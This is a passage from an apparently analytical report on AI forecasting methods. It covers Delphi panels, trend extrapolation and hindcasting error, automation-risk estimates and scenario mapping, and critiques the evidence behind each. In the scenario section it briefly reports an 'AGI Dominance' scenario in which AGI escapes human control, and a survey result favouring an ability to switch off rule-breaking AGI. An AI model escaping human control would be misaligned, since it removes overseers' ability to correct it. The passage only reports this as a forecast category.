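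This panel considered predicted arrival dates less important than the number of surveys asking for them might suggest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought these dates were less valuable because they concern abstract, poorly defined notions such as HLMI. They thought surveys were likely to be more useful for short- and medium-term forecasts, or for identifying which kinds of impact and research deserve attention.

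### How the panel rated the methods

The average method scored 3.64 for importance. Standard errors in this table use the same calculation as before.

| Method | Importance | Scorers | Standard error | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid methods | 4.52 | 6 | 0.34 | 3.78 |
| Identifying clear and effective targets | 4.29 | 7 | 0.19 | 3.67 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 6 | 0.27 | 4.40 |
| Expert adjustment | 3.80 | 5 | 0.38 | 4.60 |
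| Delphi | 3.69 | 7 | 0.36 | 4.29 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 9 | 0.37 | 4.08 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 8 | 0.56 | 3.71 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 8 | 0.42 | 3.93 |

Hybrid methods ranked first, but their lead over extrapolation (0.45) is about the size of its own standard error. Delphi's score is not clearly different from those of the average method, prediction markets or tournaments. The gap between hybrid methods and tournaments is nearly three standard errors, which is large enough to take seriously. The number of people who scored hybrid methods is also uncertain. The table gives six for importance and five for feasibility, while a footnote in the 2020 preprint gives two.

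Panel members' scores for prediction markets varied more than their scores for any other method rated by at least five people. Five of the original fifteen members had helped to develop forecasting platforms such as prediction markets, which might have been expected to produce higher scores. Because the scores were anonymous, we can't tell whether those five rated markets highly and others rated them low.

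The panel scored statistical methods higher as a group than judgmental ones. Five of the nine highest-scoring methods were statistical, and only one, the identification of good targets, came from the judgmental list. According to the article's abstract, statistical methods "seem more promising", but judgement can usefully supplement them. However, calling a method "important" could mean that it gives accurate forecasts, that forecasters cannot do without it, or that it deserves more research. The panel did not test any of the methods, so its scores cannot show which ones work.

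Gruetzemacher and colleagues hesitated to accept the low marks for judgement. They pointed to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had criticised expert judgement in two well-known books but by 2019 saw value in expert opinion about AI. They suggested that his new view deserved extra weight because he had changed a strongly held one. This argument is weak because one person's change of mind shows only that the question is open, and even a noisy panel of twelve provides more evidence than one person.

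They were more open about the study's other weaknesses. They could not tell why experts had skipped items, and their attempts to correct for the missing scores failed. Practitioners seemed to be overrepresented. All 17 people who declined had published on AI forecasting, compared with 10 of the 15 who took part. The scoring sheet also mistakenly left out one of the main first-round questions, about which forecasting targets matter most.

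Wording also affected the scores. "Aggregating into metrics for human comparison" was rated the third most important method, at 4.20, while a similar question, about building a discipline to measure AI as psychologists measure human abilities, tied for the lowest score, at 3.00. The researchers attributed the difference to semantics. They asked readers not to dismiss low-scoring items, since each item on the list had been named as a priority by at least one expert.

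### Combining data and judgement

A forecaster using mixed methods tries to use trend data and expert judgment for what each does best. A trend line can show how fast a benchmark score is rising, but not what a machine with a given score could do outside the test, or whether a new technique is about to change the trend. Experts may know something about both of these questions, although they are often poor at estimating growth rates without data.

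One proposal in the agenda is to start with SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests popular when the agenda appeared, and forecast the best score on a chosen date. A researcher would first forecast the sizes of the largest trained model and the largest cleaned dataset, then use a statistical model fitted to past results to convert those sizes into an expected score. Experts could then adjust the score for anything missing from the data, such as an unpublished method or a shortage of chips. Each part can be checked separately, so if the forecast fails, the researcher can find out whether the error came from the forecast sizes, the statistical model or the experts' adjustments.

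Expert adjustment had the highest feasibility score, 4.60, of any method that more than two people rated. (The agenda's text ranks literature reviews highest, but they scored 4.43.) The risk is that an expert who dislikes the model's output can easily overrule it, and the result is then an opinion that looks like a calculation. A careful forecaster would record both the model's output and the adjusted forecast so that others could later compare their accuracy.

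Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted only two examples of more ambitious mixtures, and acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated either in practice. One was a "holistic" framework that Gruetzemacher proposed in 2019. It combined several methods, including workshops to map possible scenarios and simulations that allow for sudden jumps in progress. The other was "full-inference-cycle tournaments", which Tetlock proposed in an unsuccessful grant application. The method with the highest score in their study therefore had almost no record in AI forecasting, although hybrids are common elsewhere.

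Their other recommendations would help to build such a record:

- run a Delphi study with doctoral students in AI on questions that the forecasting site Metaculus has also posed, and compare the two sets of forecasts with the outcomes;
- collect about a thousand old technology forecasts and analyse which methods did well, treating AI separately from computing in general;
- ask decision-makers which past forecasts would have helped them;
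- put data on all the proposed indicators of AI progress in one shared repository;
- review the existing literature on a topic before starting anything else.

The first proposal deliberately called for students because the field has so few experts that a badly designed study could use up their patience. The researchers advised anyone without experience of expert elicitation not to approach these experts.

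### Later panels on AI

Several groups have since used Delphi or something close to it. The Millennium Project, a think tank with a worldwide network of futurists, studied the governance of artificial general intelligence in phases. Its *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), funded by the Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation, gathered the views of 55 prominent people. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) followed with a much larger Delphi. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues questioned European specialists in AI policy for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* used a panel of language models.

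| Panel | Who answered | Could they revise an answer? | Subject | Dates for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 15 people, then 12 of them | No | Research priorities | Not asked |
| The Millennium Project, first phase | 55 people, about 25 of them interviewed | No | Governance of AGI | Not asked, but some people offered them |
| The Millennium Project, second phase | 229 people | Yes, until the deadline | Governance of AGI | Not asked |
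| Ojanen and colleagues | 29 people over two rounds | No, the second round had new questions | European AI governance | Not asked |
| *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* | One language model in many roles | No, each round had new questions | Future of generative AI | None, the results are qualitative |

None of these panels produced an estimate comparable to the survey dates of 2047 or 2060, so citing them as evidence about when advanced AI will arrive is a misreading. A Delphi panel can usefully discuss their questions about governance, which call for argument as much as for numbers.

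The first Millennium Project study is easy to misread in this way because several contributors mentioned time frames. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had come to think that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and would not rule out five. Stuart Russell expected the missing ideas to take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another decade to work at full scale. Yoshua Bengio saw a significant probability of superhuman AI within a few years. The three men were describing different events and none gave a numerical probability, so an average of their answers would be meaningless.

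Slides in The Millennium Project's *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023) report about 25 interviews and another 30 people "documented", although summaries of the study sometimes imply that all 55 contributors were interviewed. Some contributors sent written answers, and the researchers took other people's views from statements online. Contributors chose which of the 22 questions to address. The study is a good collection of arguments from people who rarely fill in questionnaires, but it cannot show how common each view is.

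For the second phase, the organisation used a "real-time" Delphi. It kept a questionnaire open from 15 November to 31 December 2023 rather than holding rounds, and participants could return as often as they liked to read others' comments and edit their own. This saves time and suits a scattered panel, but it removes the first round, in which participants answer independently. Early participants had little to read before they answered, while late ones could read nearly everything, and readers can't tell from the final ratings how much anyone's view changed.

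Later descriptions, including The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), refer to a survey of 335 people from 65 countries. The original report counted 338 people who signed in, of whom only 229 answered anything. The organisers did not hand-pick everyone, since the invitation, The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), appeared on a public web page with the access code.

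Participants rated possible rules for AGI and five models of global governance. The most popular rule in the first set was an ability to switch off an AGI that breaks its operating rules, which 70% rated 9 or 10 out of 10. Ratings of the governance models varied much less. About 51% of participants thought that a body of governments, companies and other groups, assisted by narrow AI systems, would be highly effective. A United Nations agency sharing its work with other international bodies got 47%, decentralised development that nobody owns 45%, internationally supervised computing centres 42%, and a UN agency with separate divisions for narrow and general AI 41%. Each percentage would have a standard error of about three points even if all 229 people had rated every model, so the panel had no clear favourite. Its second and third choices are also nearly opposite approaches.

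One participant wrote that there was a 90% chance of a "singularity event" within six years, but the organisers had not asked for dates, so this is one person's comment and not a finding of the panel. The organisers also wrote in the report's summary that many experts believe AGI could exist within three to five years, but this is background and not a panel finding either.

Ojanen and colleagues ran their study in mid-2024 as a policy Delphi, a variant meant to bring out disagreements and options. They invited 203 people, and 29 (14%) responded. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. Only 12 people answered both rounds. The researchers gave the panel general findings from the first round but not the full results, partly because of the volume of material and partly to avoid pushing people towards a consensus.

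Some of their statements were forecasts with deadlines, though they were about governance. Only 28% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that robust global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade, while 86% considered it desirable. This gap between what respondents wanted and what they expected, which also appears for citizen participation, is the study's most useful result, and it would not have shown up in a questionnaire limited to what *should* happen. Most respondents (81%) also thought that AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the following ten years. Because respondents chose labels such as "likely" instead of giving probabilities, nobody will be able to measure their calibration when the deadlines pass.

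The study also shows how much a finding of consensus can depend on its definition. Ojanen and colleagues defined high consensus as more than 80% of answers falling on two neighbouring points of a five-point scale. On whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models within a few years, 41% chose "unlikely" and 41% chose the neutral midpoint. This met the definition of high consensus, although half of the respondents counted towards it had taken no position.

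Replacing the experts with software removes the problems of recruitment and fatigue. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* used a single small model, GPT-4o mini, as both facilitator and panel. Each simulated expert had a randomly drawn nationality, education, type of experience and specialism. The experts answered open questions about the future of generative AI, the facilitator turned their answers into statements for rating from 1 to 5, and the average ratings led to new open questions. A filter removed questions that were too similar. The researchers ran the whole five-round process three times.

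The study produced themes such as geopolitical tension, unequal access and regulation. The researchers acknowledged that the model's knowledge stopped at a fixed date, that it had biases, and that the results were sensitive to the starting conditions. They also argued that simulated experts escape the bandwagon effect because no strong personality can sway them. But every member of this panel had learned from the same training data. Asking the model to play a Brazilian economist can change what it emphasises, but doesn't give it any knowledge that the simulated German engineer lacks. The panel can therefore hardly exchange information, which is what is supposed to make Delphi accurate. Running the study three times tested whether the results were repeatable, but would not reveal a blind spot that every role shared.

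## The case for extrapolating measured trends

A long series of yearly measurements lets forecasters test how far extrapolation tends to miss. They set aside the last ten years of data, extend the trend from the earlier points and compare the line with what happened. Repeating this from every possible starting year, which forecasters call hindcasting, shows the typical error one year ahead, five years ahead and so on. No expert panel has a comparable record for forecasts of human-level AI. In the 2021 research agenda, experts scored extrapolation above the average method. Its best-known success in AI involved a board game.

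### Chess ratings

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a series of games. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the formula. A player who is *d* points ahead should take this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points gives a chess player an expected score of 76%, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. A forecaster can therefore put weak programs from the 1960s and strong ones from the 1990s on the same trend line, as Russell and Norvig did when they predicted that Kasparov would be defeated in 1997.

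Computer chess improved steadily enough for extrapolation to work. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports that programs gained an average of 37.6 rating points a year between 1957 and 2019. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found one notable jump in the best yearly ratings from 1984 to 2018. The jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary progress and was partly due to faster test computers. At 37.6 points a year, a forecaster who misjudges the champion's strength by 100 points will misdate when programs reach it by less than three years.

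The forecast was exactly right only if the predicted event is taken to be the 1997 match won by Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by one point over six games, which does not prove that it was the stronger player. Levy (1997), a chess master who had bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, ranked Deep Blue among the world's top four players but did not place it above Kasparov. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) finds that computer ratings passed the highest human rating in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the human record was Kasparov's 2851. Hardware accounts for some of the nine-year difference, because Deep Blue was a specialised machine and the 2006 figure comes from tests on standard computers.

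Russell and Norvig were also forecasting only two years ahead, using thirty years of data. People retell this forecast because it succeeded, so it cannot show how often such forecasts fail.

### Hindcasts for 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the fairer test. They collected the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar panels, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested how well six rules from earlier literature would have predicted the costs. One was a general form of Moore's law, which originally said that the number of transistors on a chip doubles regularly.

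| Rule | What cost depends on | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Total production so far | Best overall |
| Wright's law with a lag | Total production a year earlier | Close to Wright's law |
| Moore's law, in general form | Time alone | Close behind, weaker at long range |
| Goddard's rule | Production in the current year | Weaker at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's rule | Total and current production | Weaker at long range |
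| Nordhaus's rule | Total production and time | Fitted past data well but forecast badly |

Nordhaus's rule failed because it overfit the past data, matching chance patterns that did not recur. A close fit to past data is therefore poor evidence that a curve can forecast.

Moore's law and Wright's law did about equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If cost falls with time *t* as e^(−*at*) and total production grows as e^(*gt*), then cost is proportional to total production raised to the power −*a*/*g*, which is Wright's law. The two rules' forecasts differ only when production growth speeds up or slows down. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two rules usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

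Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that residential solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The typical error grew from a factor of two for 2020 to a factor of five for 2030. Errors also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules, so the choice of what to extrapolate matters much more than the choice among the better rules.

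### How error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the size of the forecast error. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, changing each year by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. Shocks have a lasting effect because each year's change starts from the level reached the year before.

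The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last *m* yearly changes and extends that trend τ years ahead. Each future year adds a shock with variance σ², which comes to σ²τ in all. The estimate of μ is itself uncertain, with variance σ²/*m*, and the forecaster applies the same mistaken slope in each of the τ years, which adds σ²τ²/*m*. Together:

variance of the forecast error ≈ σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

With *m* = 10, which requires eleven annual observations, the bracket for a forecast one year ahead is 1 + 1/10 = 1.1, so the standard deviation of the error is 1.05σ. Ten years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 100/10 = 20 and the standard deviation is 4.5σ. Half of that ten-year variance comes from future shocks and half from uncertainty about the trend. The two are equal whenever the forecast horizon equals the period the data cover, and at longer horizons uncertainty about the trend contributes more.

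| Yearly changes in the data | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2σ² | 10σ² | 30σ² | 100σ² |
| 10 | 1.1σ² | 7.5σ² | 20σ² | 60σ² |
| 30 | 1.03σ² | 5.8σ² | 13σ² | 33σ² |

By this measure Russell and Norvig's forecast was easy. Two years ahead with about thirty yearly changes gives 2.1σ².

The cost of solar modules fell by about 10% a year, with σ = 0.15. A forecast from ten years of data puts the cost ten years later at 37% of its level at the time of the forecast, but an error of one standard deviation would make it 19% or 72%. Transistors had a larger σ of 0.24, and Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies were generally more volatile. But transistor costs fell so quickly (μ = −0.50) that an error of one standard deviation shifts the forecast date of a given cost by only about two years, compared with nearly seven for solar modules.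 Dates may therefore be easier to forecast from a fast, volatile series than from a slow, smooth one.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula implies, but the average squared error was about twice what it predicts. Good years tended to follow good years, so the shocks were not independent. When they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones. Their best-fitting correlation raises the ten-year figure in the example from 20σ² to about 35σ².

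Even this record somewhat overstates how accurate extrapolation is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those series could not have known which ones to drop. Still, the record compares well with some expert forecasts. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond recommended using experts and extrapolation side by side.

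### Short series and moving yardsticks

Many AI series cover only a few years. Four annual scores give three yearly changes, which makes the bracket 43 for a forecast ten years ahead. The forecaster must also estimate σ from the same changes, so the full formula multiplies the bracket by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This multiplier is 1.3 for ten changes and 2 for five. With three changes, the expected squared error is infinite.

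Collecting scores every month would help to measure volatility, but only a longer period of data would make the trend more certain. In a random walk, the estimated trend depends only on the first and last scores, because the scores between them cancel out when one averages the changes.

The more serious objection is that there is no agreed series to extend. A kilowatt-hour is the same in every decade, but most technologies lack such a fixed unit, and Farmer and Lafond's data include television sets whose quality changed greatly. HLMI has no metric at all, as *Forecasting AI Progress* acknowledges. Scores on a given benchmark have a fixed unit, but a trend cannot continue past the maximum score. Researchers released the language test GLUE in 2018 and replaced it with the harder SuperGLUE a year later, after models had overtaken GLUE's human baseline. Each replacement starts a new, short series,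 and joining it to the old one requires someone to judge how much harder the new test is, even though extrapolation was supposed to avoid relying on opinion.

Training compute has a fixed unit, which is one reason some forecasters base their forecasts on it, but it measures what goes into a system rather than what the system can do. Other researchers have looked for substitutes in the number of AI systems, the text of papers and patents, and the tasks that make up people's jobs.

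### Fitting waves to AI's history

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, modelled the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They assumed that AI develops in waves, each of which follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts slowly, rises fastest at its midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. Adding the waves gives

*N*(*t*) = *a*₀ + Σ *aᵢ* / (1 + e^(−(*t* − *mᵢ*)/*wᵢ*)),

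where *aᵢ* is the height of wave *i*, *mᵢ* its midpoint and *wᵢ* a measure of its width. A computer chose the ten numbers that best matched the data.

| Wave | Midpoint | Systems added | Approximate span |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 | 1950–1965 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 | 1967–2020 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 | 2009–2040 |

Jin and colleagues concluded that the deep-learning wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. They therefore considered a "technological singularity", in which AI surpasses people and improves explosively, unlikely in the foreseeable future. A second fit, to the number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023, also gave a midpoint of about 2024.

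The evidence for a slowdown is thin. The data stop in 2023, before the fitted midpoint, and the early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. The estimated ceiling of the third wave therefore depends heavily on the assumption that growth will level off. Jin and colleagues compared their model with others by how well each matched the past, and did not hindcast. Even on that test, a log-periodic power law did practically as well on a score that penalises extra parameters (168.9 against 168.6, where lower is better). Researchers who study financial bubbles use that curve for growth that accelerates towards a critical date, so it can imply the opposite future from a logistic curve.

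Jin and colleagues' separate fits to systems from universities, from industry and from collaborations between the two have midpoints between 2017 and 2023, and their third-wave heights add up to 1,192. The fit to all systems has a later midpoint than any of these and a height of 1,665. The fits therefore contradict one another unless systems outside the three groups make up the difference.

It is too early to tell whether the headline forecast is right, because the fitted curve puts the rate of new systems in 2026 at more than 90% of its peak, and ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide so small a decline. The fit for papers on language is easier to test. Its midpoint is 2022, and it implies that by 2026 such papers would appear at no more than half their peak rate, which is hard to reconcile with the boom in language-model research since ChatGPT.

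The conclusion about a singularity would not follow even if the forecast counts proved correct. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, but a system that automates research counts the same as a slightly better image classifier. Fewer notable systems could mean that progress had slowed, or that a few very capable systems had replaced many specialised ones.

### Early signs in papers and patents

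Forecasters can also use text mining to look for a technology that doesn't yet have its own data series. Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues argue that expert panels and historical data are too slow to keep up with computing (*Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs*, 2025). They date the term "large language model" to 2019, only three years before ChatGPT. A year after ChatGPT's release, major research databases still lacked subject headings for many of the techniques behind it.

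Sternfeld and colleagues use convergence, in which separate fields begin to rely on the same techniques, as their early sign. A language model reads the full text of each document and extracts statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "transformers use attention". Software then groups different names for the same technology, links the technologies in a network and tracks which topics increasingly occur together. The researchers applied this method to 278,625 preprints to find early scientific signs and to 9,793 American patent applications to find commercial ones. They report that it found both established and emerging cases of convergence.

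This case study was retrospective. Sternfeld and colleagues chose the subject areas and years to cover the rise of large language models, which they already knew had succeeded. They also selected patent applications that contained the phrase "large language model" or its abbreviation, a search that nobody could have run before the technology had a name. Judging how reliable the method's warnings are would require counting the convergences that were not followed by a successful technology. The method also doesn't predict dates, so it is better suited to choosing topics for an expert panel than to replacing the panel.

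Measured trends in components may be a better place to look than scientific papers. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that *MIT Technology Review*'s lists of breakthrough technologies were poor forecasts, and suggested that the magazine may have focused too much on new science. It proposed watching components such as computer chips, whose rapid improvement over decades has made new products affordable.

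### From seventy labels to 47% of jobs

The best-known estimate in this literature, by Frey and Osborne, combined opinion with statistics. At a workshop they held at Oxford in 2013, machine-learning experts helped them label 70 of roughly 700 American occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier, a statistical model, on the job characteristics that went with each label and used it to estimate the probability that each occupation was automatable. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of American jobs.

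The 47% is the share of jobs whose estimated probability of automation is above 70%, though people often repeat it as a forecast that half of all jobs will disappear. The share of jobs one would expect machines to take over can be very different. If every job's probability rose from 69% to 71%, the high-risk share would jump from zero to 100%, while the expected share would rise by only two percentage points.

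Later studies estimated that a much smaller share of jobs was at high risk of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn put 9% of American workers and 12% of Austrian workers at high risk. Another group, which applied Frey and Osborne's results to Europe, had estimated 54% of Austrian jobs. Arntz and her co-authors attributed their lower estimates to people in the same occupation doing different tasks.

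Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, trace most of the difference to the type of model. Around the end of 2017 they asked 35 Austrian specialists in machine learning and industry whether, within ten years, machines would take over a significant part of the characteristic tasks in each of the country's 100 most common occupations. They linked the answers to a survey of what workers do each day and fitted two kinds of model.

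The binary model was trained on yes-or-no labels for the roughly 45 occupations on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed. Bookkeeping clerks were labelled "yes" and cooks "no", while secretaries had no label because only 61% of the experts said "yes". A model trained on such clear cases tends to make predictions near 0% or 100%, so it puts many workers above any high cut-off. The fractional model used the share of experts who said "yes" as the label, which was 0.61 for secretaries. Its predictions were mostly in the middle of the range, and few workers passed 70%.

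The comparison shows that a headline percentage can change severalfold while the experts' opinions stay the same. It is imperfect, because the fractional model also used the occupations that the binary model left out, and it does not correct the American figure, because the Austrian experts answered a different question. The ranking of occupations barely changed, with office clerks near the top under both models and teachers and health professionals near the bottom. A government deciding whom to retrain can use that ranking with more confidence than any total.

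Neither version has the record of past errors that makes extrapolation attractive. Given one worker from a "yes" occupation and one from a "no" occupation, the Austrian binary model would rank them correctly about 94% of the time. But the labels were experts' forecasts, so the figure measures agreement with those experts. Their ten-year deadline falls around the end of 2027.

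## The case for scenarios instead of dates

Nobody can yet check most of the forecasts described so far. A survey date of 2047, for example, cannot be confirmed until 2047, which is too late to help anyone plan. Extrapolation has a track record, but mainly for quantities such as prices and chess ratings. Some forecasters think naming a year is the wrong aim and would rather describe several ways AI might develop, work out how governments and companies could prepare for each, and watch for signs of which one is happening.

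Military planners already prepare for scenarios without first agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a crisis over Taiwan. The same reasoning can apply to AI. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 40%. If a government would want its own experts in testing AI systems in either case, it can hire them without settling the disagreement.

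Other decisions do depend on the probability. For example, an emergency programme might cost $10 billion and prevent $50 billion of damage, but only if AGI arrives by 2030. It would be worth paying for only if the chance of that is above 20%, so the two forecasters would give opposite advice. Sarma and colleagues call such measures "timeline-contingent" and want decision-makers to state the timeline they are assuming. Scenarios can replace dates when the same preparation is useful in every future, but not when a choice depends on how soon AGI arrives.

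### One forecaster's record

Spyros Makridakis, a statistician known for his studies of forecast accuracy, predicted the effects of the information revolution in 1995 and those of AI in 2017. He looks back on both predictions in *The Forthcoming AGI Revolution* (2025), a preprint he wrote with a co-author and the language model Grok 3.

He counts telework, online commerce and global connectivity among his successful forecasts from 1995. But he did not foresee the explosive growth of the internet, the spread of smartphones or the influence of social media, because he assumed that progress would be gradual. In 2017 he correctly expected AI to disrupt employment and business models, but he underestimated large language models. He also paid too little attention to biased systems, public resistance to automation and rivalry between states. He concludes that forecasters should use scenario planning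 for AGI.

Makridakis was assessing his own predictions, and he gives examples instead of scoring all of them, so readers can't tell what share failed. The misses are also weaker evidence for scenarios than he suggests, because someone who fails to imagine a development will leave it out of a scenario as easily as out of a forecast. Four scenarios written in 1995 would have helped only if one of them had included something like a smartphone.

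*The Forthcoming AGI Revolution* assigns probabilities to its four new scenarios. Makridakis and his co-author give a combined 70% to "Utopian Synergy", in which AGI enhances human abilities and its benefits spread widely, and "Regulated Progress", in which an international council enforces safety rules. They give 20% to "AGI Dominance", in which AGI escapes human control, and 10% to "Developmental Stagnation". They mention some reasons, such as safety research and European regulation, but show no calculation. They also set no deadline by which one of the four must have happened, so nobody can score the probabilities.

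### From a timeline to a map

Gruetzemacher's *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) makes a more elaborate proposal that tries to keep both scenarios and dates. It argues that a timeline alone is an undesirable form of forecast. Instead, forecasters would map the technologies that might lead to transformative AI and derive the dates from that map.

Gruetzemacher gave the name "scenario mapping" to techniques that show possible developments as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows. Each node represents a possible technology or event, and an arrow from one to another means that the first would help bring about the second. A conventional scenario exercise produces three or four stories, but a map can hold dozens of developments and several routes to the same outcome. He found three existing techniques of this type and added his own, judgmental distillation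 mapping.

| Technique | Developments on the map | Gives numbers? | Main weakness, according to Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario network mapping | 30–50 | No | Slow, and needs 15–20 experts |
| Cognitive maps | 8–24 | No | Weak scenarios and little rigour |
| Fuzzy cognitive maps, which add weights to the arrows | 8–18 | Yes | Numbers of limited value |
| Judgmental distillation mapping | 6–30 | Yes | Expensive, and needs experts from many fields |

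Judgmental distillation mapping works roughly as follows.

1. The forecasting team gathers material from surveys, interviews, measured trends and the text mining of papers and patents. It can add a workshop in which experts sketch possible paths to advanced AI.
2. The team shows selected parts of this material to experts and asks them to comment on the scenarios, the forecasts and the links between them.
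3. From the replies, the team distils a large and untidy map into a small one.
4. Some nodes on the small map are technologies close enough to forecast by ordinary means. A Delphi panel, a prediction market or a group of skilled forecasters gives each of them a range of dates with probabilities.
5. A computer works out dates for the more distant nodes by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a date for each near-term technology at random from its range, follows the arrows to find when the later technologies would arrive, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which a technology has arrived by 2040 is its probability of arriving by 2040.

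An invented example shows how much a forecast depends on which developments are assumed to require others. Suppose AI that can run a laboratory requires better long-term memory and better robots, and arrives three years after both exist. Forecasters think memory is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2034, and robots in 2029, 2032 or 2040. That makes nine equally likely combinations. In order, the later dates in these combinations are 2029, 2030, 2032, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2040, 2040 and 2040. The median is 2034, and adding three years gives a median date of 2037 for the laboratory system.

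| How the technologies are linked | Median date | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed, and their dates are unrelated | 2037 | 44% |
| Both are needed, and they come early or late together | 2035 | 67% |
| Either is enough, and their dates are unrelated | 2032 | 89% |

The forecasts for memory and robots are the same in every row. The chance by 2035 doubles because experts have changed their minds about how the technologies are linked, and nobody can check that judgement in advance. Later results can show whether the forecasts for near-term technologies were accurate, which is an advantage over asking directly about human-level AI. The dates for distant nodes are still opinions, but readers can see which opinions produced them.

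Gruetzemacher made the mapping method part of a larger cycle, repeated perhaps once a year. The finished map would suggest questions for the next round. It would also go to planners, who would add the politics, economics and social change that a map of technologies omits. To do this, they would write a few broad scenarios for the public and politicians, break scenarios into finer detail, and play out the decisions in a role-playing game.

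He acknowledged that all this would take many experts and probably a dedicated team. The person running the exercise also decides what to show each expert and how to merge their answers, and so has even more influence than the facilitator of a Delphi panel. The example map in his paper uses randomly assigned dates, and he warned readers not to take it as a forecast.

### What the dissertation tried

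Gruetzemacher tested parts of the scheme in his 2020 doctoral dissertation at Auburn University, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which has the same main title as the 2019 survey preprint. To study how best to forecast transformative AI, he tried a survey, interviews, statistical analysis of publications and the Delphi technique, which produced the research agenda described earlier. He also developed and demonstrated two new scenario mapping methods.

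Two of the techniques produced forecasts. His main conclusion was that forecasting complex future technologies requires a combination of judgmental, statistical and scenario methods. He described the study as the first he knew of in any field to demonstrate a holistic forecasting framework, but the 2021 agenda, which he also led, stated that nobody had yet demonstrated his framework in practice. The dissertation tried out the framework's components but did not run the full cycle for several years. It shows that researchers can apply these techniques to questions about AI, but not that combining them makes forecasts more accurate, because there were no outcomes to compare with forecasts of transformative AI.

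### Four futures from a survey

Forecasters can also assemble scenarios from survey answers. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as how suddenly capabilities rise, who develops them and how strong international governance is. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. Choosing one condition from every dimension gives 15,116,544 possible futures. (They speak of 47 conditions, but their results list 46, and the total fits 46.)

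Kilian and colleagues recruited people from AI companies, universities, risk organisations and online forums on AI safety. Seventy-nine people rated how likely each condition was, and 42 rated how large its impact would be. Some participants found impact harder to judge because it required more speculation. The researchers then averaged the ratings for pairs of conditions and used a clustering program to sort pairs with similar scores into four groups, each of which became a scenario.

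| Scenario | What happens | Advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, and progress is slow and decentralised | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Large companies compete, and technology outpaces institutions | 2042–2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited systems become powerful by working together | 2042–2062 |
| Emergence | An arms race leads to a sudden jump in one centralised project | Before 2042 |

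Emergence was the least likely of the four scenarios and would have the greatest impact. The networks scenario is the most useful product of the exercise. Respondents gave a likelihood of 66 out of 100 to an "ecology" of interacting AI systems, compared with 51 for a single general intelligence. Asking experts only for the year of HLMI would not reveal that many of them expect AI to take a different form.

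The likelihood scores are not probabilities, however. Respondents gave 42 to arrival in under 20 years, 66 to arrival in 20 to 40 years and 43 to arrival after more than 40. Only one of these can happen, so their probabilities could not total more than 100%, but the scores total 151. The scores for general intelligence (51) and a competitive, moderately fast transition (55) are also averaged into a joint score of 53. If the scores were probabilities, the chance of both happening could not exceed 51%, and would be 28% if the two were independent.

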